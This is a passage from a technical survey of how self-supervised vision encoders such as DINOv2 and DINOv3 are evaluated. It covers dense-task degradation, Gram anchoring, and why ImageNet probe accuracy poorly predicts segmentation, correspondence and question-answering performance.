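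For segmentation, DINOv2 compared its frozen ViT-g with other groups' fine-tuned models. A linear layer on the last four blocks, with predictions averaged over several image sizes, reached 53.0 mIoU on ADE20K. A fully fine-tuned MAE with a larger decoder had reached 53.6. With a heavy decoder, the frozen ViT-g reached 60.2, against 62.9 for the best published system at the time. As with DINOv3's detector, the comparison doesn't include a fine-tuned version of the same backbone, so it doesn't measure the effect of freezing.

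In the same tables, ImageNet accuracy can be a poor predictor of performance on dense tasks. OpenCLIP is an open reproduction of CLIP. All figures come from linear layers on frozen features.

| Backbone | ImageNet accuracy | ADE20K mIoU | NYUv2 depth error |
|---|---|---|---|
| DINOv2 ViT-g | 86.5 | 49.0 | 0.344 |
| OpenCLIP ViT-G | 86.2 | 39.3 | 0.541 |
| iBOT ViT-L | 82.3 | 44.6 | 0.417 |
| MAE ViT-H | 76.6 | 33.3 | 0.517 |

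OpenCLIP is 0.3 points behind DINOv2 on ImageNet but almost 10 points behind on segmentation. iBOT is 4 points behind OpenCLIP on ImageNet but clearly better on segmentation and depth estimation. A non-linear decoder narrows the gap in depth error between OpenCLIP and DINOv2 from 0.197 to 0.135.

The choice of pretraining data can have the same effect. Oquab and colleagues trained one ViT-g on 142 million random web images and another on ImageNet-22K for the same number of steps. The model trained on the random images had lower ImageNet accuracy (83.3% against 85.9%) but better segmentation (48.5 against 46.6), so choosing the data by ImageNet accuracy would have meant rejecting the better set for segmentation.

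### What happened during DINOv3's training

*DINOv3* kept the learning rate and other settings constant because its seven-billion-parameter model was planned to train for a very long time. Two linear probes were fitted during training, one on the class token for ImageNet classification and one on the patch tokens for Pascal VOC segmentation. ImageNet accuracy rose throughout, but segmentation performance peaked at around 200,000 steps and then declined, ending below its early level. Segmentation performance also declined after about 200,000 steps for a ViT-g, though less severely.

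To find out what had changed, the team compared one patch's features with those of every other patch in the image. At 200,000 steps, the most similar patches lay in sensible, well-defined regions, but by 600,000 steps many unrelated patches had become similar too. Patch tokens also grew steadily more similar to the class token, which suggests that they were losing local information and increasingly describing the whole image. The size of the patch features stayed stable, so the team ruled out another known defect, in which a few patches develop abnormally large features.

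Smaller models show this decline too. Dai, Xu and colleagues (2025), in *Exploring Structural Degradation in Dense Representations for Self-supervised Learning*, found that the final checkpoint segmented worse than an earlier one in all sixteen self-supervised methods they tested. When they trained and tested DINO on the same dataset, COCO, the final checkpoint was still 4.0 points below the best, so a mismatch between datasets can't be the cause. Fine-tuning the backbone did not fully close the gap, at least under the recipes they used.

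Dai and colleagues proposed a label-free score for choosing a checkpoint. The score is higher when patch features form compact clusters that are far apart, and it includes a term for how many independent directions the features occupy. Choosing checkpoints this way raised mIoU by 3.0% on average. In their experiments, earlier label-free scores designed for whole-image tasks correlated negatively with dense performance. Their analysis also suggests that dense performance declines for more than one reason. MoCo v3's patch features collapsed into fewer directions, while DINO's classes became harder to separate.

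*CODI*, whose fine-tuned detection scores appeared earlier, offers an explanation based on the class token's attention. Suppose the class token's output is z = Σ πⱼvⱼ, where πⱼ is its attention weight on patch j and vⱼ is what that patch contributes. If the image-level loss has gradient g with respect to z, then

$$\frac{\partial L}{\partial v_i} = \pi_i\, g$$

A patch with 1% of the attention receives a tenth of the training signal that a patch with 10% receives. A few patches, such as those showing an animal's eyes, may be enough to identify an image, so the others get little guidance about its content. In a trained model, attention and gradient size had a rank correlation of 0.925, and segmentation errors were concentrated on patches with little attention.

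*CODI* addresses this by mixing 10% of the teacher's class-token output into the training target for each masked patch. This improved segmentation, depth and classification over a DINOv2 model with matched pretraining. The result is hard to reconcile with the explanation in *DINOv3*, that patch tokens deteriorate as they become more like the class token. Both explanations rest largely on quantities that change together during training, and the best amount of whole-image information in a patch token may be more than zero but less than long training produces.

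### Gram anchoring

The DINOv3 team's remedy leaves the class token alone and constrains the similarities between patches. Put the P patch features of an image in the rows of a matrix X, with each row scaled to length 1. The entry of XXᵀ in row i and column j is then the cosine similarity of patches i and j. The added loss compares this matrix, called a Gram matrix, for the model in training (S) and for an earlier checkpoint, the Gram teacher (G):

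$$L_{\text{Gram}} = \lVert X_S X_S^\top - X_G X_G^\top \rVert_F^2$$

The double bars with subscript F mean the sum of squared entries. If two patches have a similarity of 0.2 in the early checkpoint and 0.7 in the current model, the pair adds 0.25 to the loss for each of its two entries in the matrix. The model can keep learning because its features can still change as long as the similarities between patches in the image stay the same. For example, rotating all the features together leaves XXᵀ unchanged, as it does in CKA.

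The team switched the loss on after a million steps, when the patch features had already deteriorated, and dense scores improved within 10,000 steps. They then replaced the Gram teacher every 10,000 steps with the current running-average teacher. They also tried giving the Gram teacher images with twice the width and height, then shrinking its feature maps, which smooths them. The table gives linear results on frozen features.

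| Gram teacher | ImageNet accuracy | ADE20K mIoU | NYUv2 depth error |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 88.2 | 50.3 | 0.307 |
| From step 200,000 | 88.0 | 53.6 | 0.285 |
| From step 200,000, larger images | 88.0 | 55.7 | 0.281 |
| From step 100,000, larger images | 87.9 | 55.7 | 0.284 |

Segmentation gained 5.4 points and depth error fell by 8%, while ImageNet accuracy barely changed. Judged by the ImageNet probe alone, the new loss would have seemed slightly harmful. A Gram teacher taken from step 1,000,000 gave worse results, as expected if the benefit comes from the early checkpoint's patch similarities. These experiments are stronger evidence than the training curves that disordered similarities hurt dense tasks, because the team changed the similarities directly.

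Weng, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *The Locality Trade-off in Masked Patch Self-Distillation*, repeated the experiment on smaller models pretrained on ImageNet and got a more mixed result. They started the Gram loss at epoch 260 of 300, with a checkpoint from epoch 250 as the first Gram teacher. In one version the checkpoint came from the same DINO-plus-iBOT run, and in the other it came from a run trained with DINO's loss alone.

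With a ViT-B, tracking on DAVIS rose from 55.5 to 57.6 with the standard teacher and to 61.4 with the DINO teacher, while segmentation and detection changed little. With a ViT-L, the standard teacher improved segmentation and detection but made tracking worse, and the DINO teacher had roughly the opposite effect. Weng and colleagues suggested that the loss preserves the teacher's similarities, including its weaknesses. If so, a gain in segmentation doesn't show that the model has recovered local information in general.

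### Classification and dense scores in the same models

A model's image classification and dense prediction can improve together. *Vision Pretraining for Dense Spatial Perception* (2026) reports that adding a boundary-based training target to a DINO-plus-iBOT ViT-L raised k-NN accuracy on ImageNet from 81.6% to 82.4% and cut depth error on NYUv2 from 0.474 to 0.440. Developers still have to measure both to know whether both have improved.

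*Probing the Mid-level Vision Capabilities of Self-Supervised Learning* (Chen, Marks and Cheng, 2024; published at CVPR 2025) is the largest controlled comparison of the two kinds of score. It covers 22 published models, 17 with a ResNet-50 backbone and five with a ViT-B, all pretrained on ImageNet-1K. "Mid-level" tasks concern shape and layout and don't require naming objects. Chen et al. trained a non-linear decoder on frozen features to separate objects from background, estimate depth and predict surface normals (the direction each surface faces). The correspondence and image similarity tasks needed no training.

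For each task, the table shows R², the share of the variation in the models' scores explained by a linear fit on their ImageNet linear-probing accuracy.

| Task | R² with ImageNet accuracy |
|---|---|
| Image similarity | 0.78 |
| Separating objects from background | 0.70 |
| Correspondence, single objects | 0.36 |
| Depth, single objects | 0.34 |
| Surface normals, single objects | 0.27 |
| Depth, indoor scenes | 0.23 |
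| Surface normals, indoor scenes | 0.08 |
| Correspondence, indoor scenes | 0.03 |

Performance on the geometric tasks is the hardest to predict from ImageNet accuracy. Results on depth and surface normals correlate well with one another, with Pearson coefficients between 0.64 and 0.93. Results on indoor correspondence do not correlate with those on any other task, and their correlation with indoor depth is only 0.05.

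Chen, Marks and Cheng reported that among seven contrastive methods, those with higher ImageNet accuracy did worse on depth and surface normals. The R² values of 0.13 and 0.31 are too small to establish a trend from seven models.

MaskFeat shows the mismatch most clearly. It had the lowest average transfer accuracy after fine-tuning in Marks and colleagues' study, yet it was among the best models here on depth and surface normals. The authors attribute this to its edge-based training target. MAE did poorly, predicting indoor depth to within a factor of 1.25 for 66.2% of pixels, against 79.4% for DINO's ViT-B. In Oquab and colleagues' tables, however, MAE's ViT-H has a lower depth error than DINO's ViT-B, with both a linear layer and a non-linear decoder. MAE's rank probably depends on model size, since its ViT-L also did better than its ViT-B in the 22-model study.

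A larger model does not improve every dense score. Moving from iBOT's ViT-B to its ViT-L raised scene depth accuracy from 81.3% to 85.1% but lowered scene correspondence from 20.0% to 14.8%.

### Agreement among the largest models

The DINOv3 team ran linear and training-free tests on the strongest public models. Among these, SigLIP 2 and PEcore, the general-purpose version of Perception Encoder, learned from image captions. AM-RADIO learned to imitate several other models, including DINOv2 and CLIP. Web-DINO and Franca follow DINO's general approach with different data.

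| Backbone | ImageNet, linear | ADE20K mIoU | NYUv2 depth error | SPair correspondence | DAVIS tracking |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| PEcore ViT-G | 89.3 | 38.9 | 0.590 | 23.1 | 49.8 |
| SigLIP 2 ViT-g | 89.1 | 42.7 | 0.494 | 42.6 | 62.9 |
| DINOv3, 7 billion | 88.4 | 55.9 | 0.309 | 58.7 | 83.3 |
| AM-RADIO ViT-g | 88.0 | 53.0 | 0.340 | 56.8 | 81.4 |
| DINOv2 ViT-g | 87.3 | 49.5 | 0.372 | 56.1 | 76.6 |
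| Web-DINO, 7 billion | 85.9 | 42.7 | 0.466 | 32.2 | 69.5 |
| Franca ViT-g | 84.8 | 46.3 | 0.445 | 51.0 | 66.5 |

The four dense scores rank these seven models almost identically, with a rank correlation of at least 0.89 for every pair when lower depth error counts as better. ImageNet accuracy has a rank correlation of −0.18 to −0.32 with each dense score. The two caption-trained models cause most of that disagreement. Without them, ImageNet accuracy and segmentation have a rank correlation of 0.9. The MoCo detection results showed a similar split within and between families.

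Results on other dense tests in the same paper are less consistent. AM-RADIO has a lower depth error than DINOv2 on NYUv2's indoor scenes but a higher one on KITTI's roads (2.92 against 2.62). The team also ran an algorithm that finds the main object in an image by grouping similar patches, without labels. DINO's ViT-S from 2021 located the object in 61.1% of Pascal VOC 2007 images and DINOv2's ViT-g in 55.6%, although DINOv2 is far better at segmentation with a linear layer. A trained layer can probably ignore irregularities in the patch features, as it can ignore MAE's positional noise.

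### Correspondence as a stand-in for dense tasks

If dense scores often agree, a test that needs no training could replace those that take more compute. *Two Global Crops Suffice* proposes correspondence for this purpose. The study pretrained more than 20 versions of a ViT-L on ImageNet for 100 epochs and scored each on classification, correspondence, depth, object pose, tracking and segmentation.

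Changing the training views and losses could raise a model's classification score while lowering its segmentation score. A model trained with both DINO's and iBOT's losses but no small crops scored 74.1% under a linear probe on ImageNet and 27.1 mIoU on ADE20K segmentation. A model trained with DINO's loss alone and eight small crops per image scored 79.3% on ImageNet and 16.4 mIoU on ADE20K.

Another set of runs in the study used two crops per image, with the crop size fixed in each run at a value from 16% to 84% of the image. Linear accuracy was highest at 40%, semantic correspondence at 60% and geometric correspondence at 72%. We can use the published scores of these eight models to calculate how well each candidate predicts the ranking on each dense task.

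| Dense task | Rank correlation with linear accuracy | Rank correlation with semantic correspondence |
|---|---|---|
| Segmentation | 0.12 | 0.96 |
| Object pose | 0.10 | 0.95 |
| Tracking | −0.05 | 0.90 |
| Depth | 0.83 | 0.36 |

Semantic correspondence predicts performance on three of the four tasks far better than linear accuracy does, with depth as the exception. The paper's main text groups depth with the tasks that do best with crops of 60% or more, but its results show the lowest depth error with 32% crops. Eight versions of one model are a narrow basis for a general rule, and depth errors differed little between the middle crop sizes.

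Weng and colleagues' results limit the proposal further, because matching patches is not a single ability. They pretrained ViTs of four sizes with DINO's loss, with and without iBOT's patch loss. Adding the patch loss improved classification, segmentation and detection at every size. To test matching, they cut a region out of an image, enlarged it, and checked whether each patch of the enlarged crop was most similar to a patch from that region in the original image. When the region covered a tenth of the image, adding the patch loss lowered accuracy by 11.8 points for a ViT-S and 16.9 for a ViT-B, but raised it by 3.3 for a ViT-L and 4.0 for a ViT-H. Tracking followed the same pattern.

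They also trained linear decoders to recover colour, edges and texture from the patch tokens. In the two larger models, iBOT made all of these harder to recover from the last block, even as matching improved. Models trained without iBOT were often better at retrieving altered copies of an image, which depends on such details. Segmentation scores are therefore not a reliable way to choose a backbone for tracking or copy detection, and the ViT-S and ViT-B results show that a model can segment better than another but match worse.

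## Captioning and visual question answering with pretrained encoders

Researchers can also test patch tokens by passing them to a language model, asking it for a caption or the answer to a question, and scoring its output. Many image encoders are now used mainly in such systems. In two 2026 studies, systems whose encoders had higher linear-probe accuracy often gave no better answers.

### From patch tokens to text

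A connector C, usually one to three layers, maps each of the encoder's patch tokens f(x) to a vector of the length that the text model uses for words. The text model then writes its output y one token at a time:

$$p(y_1,\dots,y_T \mid x, q) = \prod_{t=1}^{T} p\big(y_t \mid y_1,\dots,y_{t-1},\ C(f(x)),\ q\big)$$

where q is the question or instruction. The image can enter in two ways. Beyer, Wan and colleagues (2023), in *A Study of Autoregressive Decoders for Multi-Tasking in Computer Vision*, trained a new decoder in which each word vector gathers information from the image tokens through attention. Kuo and Cascante-Bonilla (2026), in *Do VLMs Need Vision Transformers?*, followed LLaVA, a widely copied design that places the image tokens in front of the words, as if they were part of the prompt.

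If the encoder stays frozen, the test resembles attentive probing with a very large head. Kuo and Cascante-Bonilla trained a seven-billion-parameter language model on top of encoders with 22 to 242 million parameters, so the head was roughly 30 to 300 times the size of the encoder. If the encoder is trained too, the test is a form of end-to-end fine-tuning.

### Scoring captions

The usual measure for captions is CIDEr, which Ramakrishna Vedantam, Lawrence Zitnick and Devi Parikh introduced in 2015. It compares a model's caption c with a set S of captions that people wrote for the same image. For each phrase length n from one to four words, CIDEr turns a caption into a vector gₙ with one entry per phrase. The entry is the phrase's frequency in the caption times log(N/d), where N is the number of images in the test set and d is the number whose human captions contain the phrase. The score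 for length n is the average cosine similarity

$$\mathrm{CIDEr}_n(c, S) = \frac{1}{|S|}\sum_{s \in S} \frac{g_n(c)\cdot g_n(s)}{\lVert g_n(c)\rVert\,\lVert g_n(s)\rVert}$$

and the final score averages over the four lengths. With 5,000 test images, a word that occurs in the captions of all of them has weight log 1 = 0. A word that occurs for only 50, such as "giraffe", has weight log 100 ≈ 4.6. The common version also penalises repeated words and mismatched lengths, and it multiplies the result by ten. Papers then report it as a percentage, so scores above 100 are normal.

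CIDEr measures how closely a caption matches human-written ones, so the score depends heavily on the decoder. Beyer and colleagues trained one decoder on ten tasks at once, with the task's name before each target text. With the same frozen encoder but no task names, a two-layer decoder's CIDEr on COCO fell from 117.4 to 42.5, because the decoder often performed ImageNet classification instead of captioning.

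### Decoders on frozen encoders

Beyer and colleagues compared three ViT-B encoders with the same 12-layer decoder. One was pretrained on image-text pairs with a contrastive loss, and the other two, DeiT-III and AugReg, were pretrained on ImageNet-22K labels. None was self-supervised. The captioning rows show CIDEr scores, and the other rows show accuracy in per cent.

| Task | Image-and-text pairs | Labels, DeiT-III | Labels, AugReg |
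|---|---|---|---|
| ImageNet classification | 82.8 | 83.2 | 81.3 |
| COCO captions | 118.7 | 104.5 | 106.4 |
| Flickr30k captions | 54.6 | 38.9 | 43.1 |
| Questions about text in images | 58.9 | 36.0 | 36.0 |
| General questions, VQAv2 | 64.1 | 49.2 | 50.7 |

The three encoders score within two points of each other on ImageNet, where additional training on ImageNet-1K helps DeiT-III's score. But the encoder trained on text leads by 12 to 14 points on COCO captions and by about 23 on reading. It also saw far more varied images, so the comparison can't separate the effect of text from that of the data.

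Updating the text-trained encoder along with the decoder changed little. CIDEr on COCO rose from 118.7 to 119.4 and accuracy on reading questions from 58.9% to 59.6%. Starting the encoder from random weights lowered the scores to 96.2 and 40.5%. The ten tasks together have fewer than two million training images, too few to replace the pretraining.

The frozen encoder failed on one task, in which the decoder had to write out a segmentation of the whole image as a sequence of codes. Beyer and colleagues report a score of 5.0 with the encoder frozen and 32.1 after fine-tuning at a higher learning rate. This is consistent with the weak segmentation scores of caption-trained models under frozen dense probes.

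*Image Captioners Are Scalable Vision Learners Too* (Tschannen, Kumar and colleagues, 2023) removed the difference in data by training encoders on the same billion web images and their accompanying text, with nearly equal compute, using either a contrastive loss like CLIP's or a captioning loss. In its captioning method, CapPa, a decoder predicts the image's text from the encoder's tokens. For 75% of the examples, the decoder must predict all the words at once, so it can rely only on the image. The first row of the table shows results for a linear probe trained on ten images per class, and the other rows show results for a small decoder trained on the frozen encoder.

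| Test | CapPa, ViT-B | Contrastive, ViT-B | CapPa, ViT-L | Contrastive, ViT-L |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ImageNet, linear, ten images per class | 59.1 | 59.7 | 70.6 | 69.8 |
| ImageNet, decoder | 81.3 | 81.4 | 84.4 | 84.7 |
| COCO captions, CIDEr | 117.9 | 116.3 | 125.8 | 123.2 |
| Flickr30k captions, CIDEr | 80.5 | 77.1 | 89.3 | 85.5 |
| Questions about text in images | 62.2 | 56.5 | 65.6 | 61.3 |
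| General questions, VQAv2 | 68.3 | 66.7 | 70.9 | 68.5 |

These encoders tie on ImageNet accuracy, but the captioning-trained one is better on every language task, and its lead of 4 to 6 points on reading is many times the variation between runs. This is likely because a contrastive loss requires the encoder to keep only enough detail to pick the right text out of a batch, while a captioning loss rewards it for keeping whatever helps predict each word. Tschannen and colleagues found that the advantage could be larger when the decoder was a pretrained, partly frozen language model.

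The contrastive encoder remained slightly better on some classification sets, such as food photographs (92.0% against 90.9% for the ViT-Bs). When labels were plentiful, the captioning-trained encoders were competitive on classification. The two kinds of encoder thus differ mostly on language tasks.

### Question answering and the blind baseline

Cambrian-1, a 2024 project by Shengbang Tong and colleagues, made question answering a standard way to compare encoders. A researcher connects an encoder to a language model, trains the system on a fixed set of requests and answers (called instruction tuning), and scores it on 16 benchmarks in four groups: general questions, knowledge, reading text and charts, and vision-centric questions, such as those about spatial relations. On most of these benchmarks, an answer is correct only if it matches the reference. Others, such as TextVQA, compare it with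 ten people's answers and give full credit if at least three match.

A language model can often guess the right answer without the image. A blind baseline measures how often by running the same test with no image. In *Unbundling Multimodal Vision Encoding*, Brown, Hoang and colleagues (2026) replaced every image with zeros during both instruction tuning and testing, so that the model could still learn which answers are common. The table compares the results of their 1.7-billion-parameter language model with those of a model of the same size that had an image encoder and real images.

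| Benchmark group | Blank images | Real images | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| General | 33.4 | 55.2 | 21.8 |
| Knowledge | 31.3 | 36.0 | 4.7 |
| Text and charts | 3.7 | 37.0 | 33.3 |
| Vision-centric | 43.5 | 45.6 | 2.1 |
| Average | 28.0 | 43.4 | 15.4 |

A model can get almost two-thirds of the average score without an image. On the vision-centric group, a small model with image input scores barely higher than one without it, at least at this amount of training. Many questions in that group offer only a few options. The blind baseline is slightly too high, because that model had spent all of its earlier training on text and was a somewhat better language model.

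Several other parts of the system move the score by more than most encoders differ from one another:

- **The language model's size.** With similar total compute, Brown and colleagues' average was 49.0 for a language model of 1.7 billion parameters and 51.9 for one of four billion.
- **Resolution and the number of image tokens.** In Kuo and Cascante-Bonilla's tests, a frozen SigLIP encoder scored 42.1% on TextVQA with images 224 pixels wide (256 tokens) and 55.5% with images 384 pixels wide (729 tokens).
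- **The connector.** For one large encoder trained for object detection, a third connector layer raised the question-answering score from 57.6 to 63.6. On localisation, where the model must give the box around an object that the prompt describes, the score rose from 13.1 to 44.6.
- **The training data and its timing.** Brown and colleagues normally trained the language model on images from the first step. When they held images back for the first quarter of training and then showed the same total number, the average fell from 42.5 to 35.0.

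TextVQA can stop measuring the encoder when the prompt includes the text in the image. Without that text, Kuo and Cascante-Bonilla's 15 main encoders all scored between 10% and 13%, so they could hardly read. With it, all 15 scored between 43% and 45%, whatever their architecture or size.

### Self-supervised encoders in question answering

In *Scaling Language-Free Visual Representation Learning*, Fan, Tong and colleagues (2025) tested whether self-supervised encoders could match CLIP and other text-trained encoders, which had for some years seemed the natural choice for language tasks. They trained the Web-SSL models, which have one to seven billion parameters, on images alone from a billion-scale web collection, and compared them with CLIP models on the 16 Cambrian-1 benchmarks at several model and dataset sizes. With enough parameters and data, the self-supervised encoders matched the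 text-trained ones in every group of benchmarks, including text and charts. Encoders can therefore learn to read signs and graphs without text supervision, presumably because web images contain so much writing.

The same family looks weaker under a linear probe. In the DINOv3 team's comparison, its Web-DINO model trailed both SigLIP 2 and the much smaller DINOv2 ViT-g on ImageNet. Fan and colleagues proposed question answering as a complement to the usual tests, and their larger experiments showed scaling trends that smaller ones had missed. The two sets of results aren't a controlled comparison, though, because Fan and colleagues' text-trained baselines were CLIP models, not SigLIP 2.

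Smaller self-supervised encoders have done much worse. Kuo and Cascante-Bonilla compared frozen ViT-L encoders at the same resolution and with 256 tokens each. CLIP scored 71.1 on question answering and 50.7 on localisation, while DINOv2 scored 61.7 and 14.3. On TextVQA, DINOv2 scored 12.7%, no better than encoders trained on ImageNet labels, while CLIP scored 37.3%.

DINOv2's low localisation score probably does not reflect the quality of its features, which do very well on segmentation and depth. Even a ViT-S trained on ImageNet labels scored higher (17.8). The connector is a more likely cause. When Kuo and Cascante-Bonilla combined DINOv2 with SigLIP, the localisation score was 17.9 with the default two-layer connector and 53.6 with a three-layer one, compared with 44.3 for SigLIP alone. They did not report DINOv2 alone with the larger connector, so it is uncertain how far it really trails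 CLIP.

### Larger encoders that probe better

Kuo and Cascante-Bonilla's main experiment tests whether a better linear probe means a better encoder for a language model, but its encoders were trained on ImageNet-1K labels, so it doesn't directly test self-supervised pretraining. They froze 15 encoders from four families, each producing 196 image tokens, and trained the same language model with each on 665,000 instruction examples. Two of the families, ViT and MaxViT, rely on attention. VMamba scans the grid of tokens in four directions, updating a running summary, and MambaVision combines such scans with attention. The probe column gives linear accuracy averaged over 13 classification datasets.

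| Encoder | Parameters (millions) | Linear probe | Question answering | Localisation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ViT-S | 22 | 39.2 | 57.3 | 17.8 |
| ViT-B | 87 | 49.9 | 57.2 | 13.9 |
| MaxViT-T | 31 | 69.2 | 58.8 | 15.8 |
| MaxViT-B | 119 | 78.1 | 57.6 | 11.4 |
| MaxViT-L | 212 | 75.9 | 57.3 | 10.8 |
| MambaVision-T | 32 | 37.0 | 54.4 | 21.0 |
| MambaVision-L | 228 | 49.3 | 56.9 | 31.5 |
| VMamba-T | 30 | 73.7 | 62.1 | 39.2 |
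| VMamba-B | 80 | 78.9 | 61.4 | 27.9 |

Within the ViT, MaxViT and VMamba families, the largest encoder has a better probe score than the smallest, but the language model does worse at question answering and localisation when paired with it. Larger MambaVision encoders are better on all three measures. The losses in question answering are small, from 0.1 to 1.5 points, and each system was trained with a single random seed. The losses in localisation are much larger.

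Kuo and Cascante-Bonilla concluded that ImageNet accuracy and model size don't reliably predict an encoder's performance with a language model. The full set of scores supports this for ImageNet accuracy, which has a rank correlation of only 0.09 with question answering over the 15 encoders. The 13-dataset linear probe has a correlation of 0.88 with question answering but −0.09 with localisation. The probe is therefore useful for identifying the better encoder families for question answering, although it is misleading about size within three of them, and it doesn't predict whether the language model can find an object.

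They suggested that large encoders overfit to the classification objective, keeping information that identifies the main object and discarding information about where things are. Results from encoders trained further on detection or segmentation fit this idea. A ViT-B with extra detection training scored 43.7 on localisation, against 13.9 for the plain ViT-B, although its images were also much larger and gave 4,096 tokens. The probe may also have misjudged some encoders, because Kuo and Cascante-Bonilla used the same learning rate for all of them. Lee and colleagues' experiments with borrowed recipes showed that this can give very poor results for features of an unusual scale.

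### Longer pretraining without better answers

Brown and colleagues asked whether an encoder needs separate pretraining. They trained every part of the system themselves, including the language model, and used the same encoder design throughout, a vision transformer with 0.4 billion parameters. In one experiment, they pretrained this encoder for 2 to 13 passes over a set of image-and-text pairs using MetaCLIP, a contrastive method like CLIP's, so these encoders are text-trained. They then joined each encoder to a new 1.7-billion-parameter language model and trained the two together on text and captioned images, with the same amount of further training for each encoder.

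| Encoder at the start of joint training | ImageNet, linear | Question-answering average |
|---|---|---|
| Pretrained, 2 passes | 80.4 | 43.2 |
| Pretrained, 4 passes | 80.6 | 42.2 |
| Pretrained, 8 passes | 82.0 | 42.7 |
| Pretrained, 13 passes | 84.4 | 41.6 |
| Random weights | – | 43.5 |

With longer pretraining, linear accuracy rose by 4 points, but the question-answering average fell slightly. The decline is too irregular to show that longer pretraining does harm. Lowering the encoder's learning rate tenfold, which would protect its pretrained features, gave 43.1, so the loss of those features through fast updates doesn't explain the result.

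The encoder that started from random weights did as well as any other. Beyer and colleagues' random-weight encoder lost 22 points of CIDEr, but it had far less later training. Brown and colleagues' settings imply that the joint stage showed each encoder roughly 200 million captioned images, about a hundred times as many as Beyer and colleagues' ten tasks contain. Similarly, the detectors that He, Girshick and Dollár trained from scratch caught up with pretrained ones when trained for long enough.

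The encoder's weights changed during joint training, so the experiment tests pretraining as a starting point. Brown and colleagues froze only one encoder, a text-trained checkpoint, and its average fell from 47.5 to 45.5. One checkpoint isn't enough to show whether ImageNet accuracy predicts how useful an encoder is when frozen.

Their appendix includes a self-supervised encoder, which allows a more direct comparison. They pretrained the same design with equal compute in four ways: Web-SSL's self-supervised method on images alone, MetaCLIP, and the two captioning methods that Tschannen and colleagues had used, plain captioning and CapPa. They counted pretraining toward each system's total compute, so the encoder with random weights got more joint training. The last two columns show question-answering averages with language models of two sizes.

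| Encoder | Learned from | ImageNet, linear | 1.7 billion | 4 billion |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Web-SSL method | images only | 61.5 | 49.3 | 48.1 |
| MetaCLIP | images and text | 73.0 | 47.5 | 46.5 |
| Plain captioning | images and text | 72.0 | 48.3 | 46.6 |
| CapPa | images and text | 69.6 | 47.2 | – |
| Random weights | no pretraining | – | 49.0 | 51.2 |

Of the four pretrained encoders, the self-supervised one has the lowest ImageNet linear-probe accuracy, by 8 points, but the highest question-answering average with both language models. Choosing an encoder by its ImageNet probe accuracy would therefore have ruled out the best one for question answering.

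The probe score is low partly because the probe averages the patch tokens and trains on only 50 images per class. Web-SSL's method applies part of its loss to the class token, so probing the patch average probably gives Web-SSL too low a score, as it did for DINO. Averaging the patches is still reasonable because the language model also receives only the patch tokens.

The self-supervised encoder's lead is also narrow. It comes mostly from the vision-centric questions, where the encoder scored 55.5 and MetaCLIP scored 50.2. On text and charts, it was half a point behind. With the larger language model, all the pretrained encoders scored at least 3 points below the randomly initialized one. Pretraining used about 27% of the total compute with the larger model, compared with 15% with the smaller one, so less was left for joint training.

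Many developers start from a language model already trained on text, and Brown and colleagues tested that case too. They trained a 1.7-billion-parameter model on text alone and then added images. The encoder that started with random weights did better than the pretrained MetaCLIP encoder, even without counting the compute used to pretrain MetaCLIP. They suggested that MetaCLIP's features, which miss fine detail, are harder to adapt to a language model that already relies on text.

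An encoder of some kind still helped. When the language model received raw image patches instead, its average fell from 44.4 to 39.0. Enlarging the language model by 0.4 billion parameters, the size of the removed encoder, did not close the gap.

Brown and colleagues pretrained their encoders on the same images they used for joint training. A released encoder has learned from other data (SigLIP 2, for example, from 40 billion image-and-text samples), so their results don't rule out a benefit from starting with one, particularly for a developer who has far fewer captioned images.
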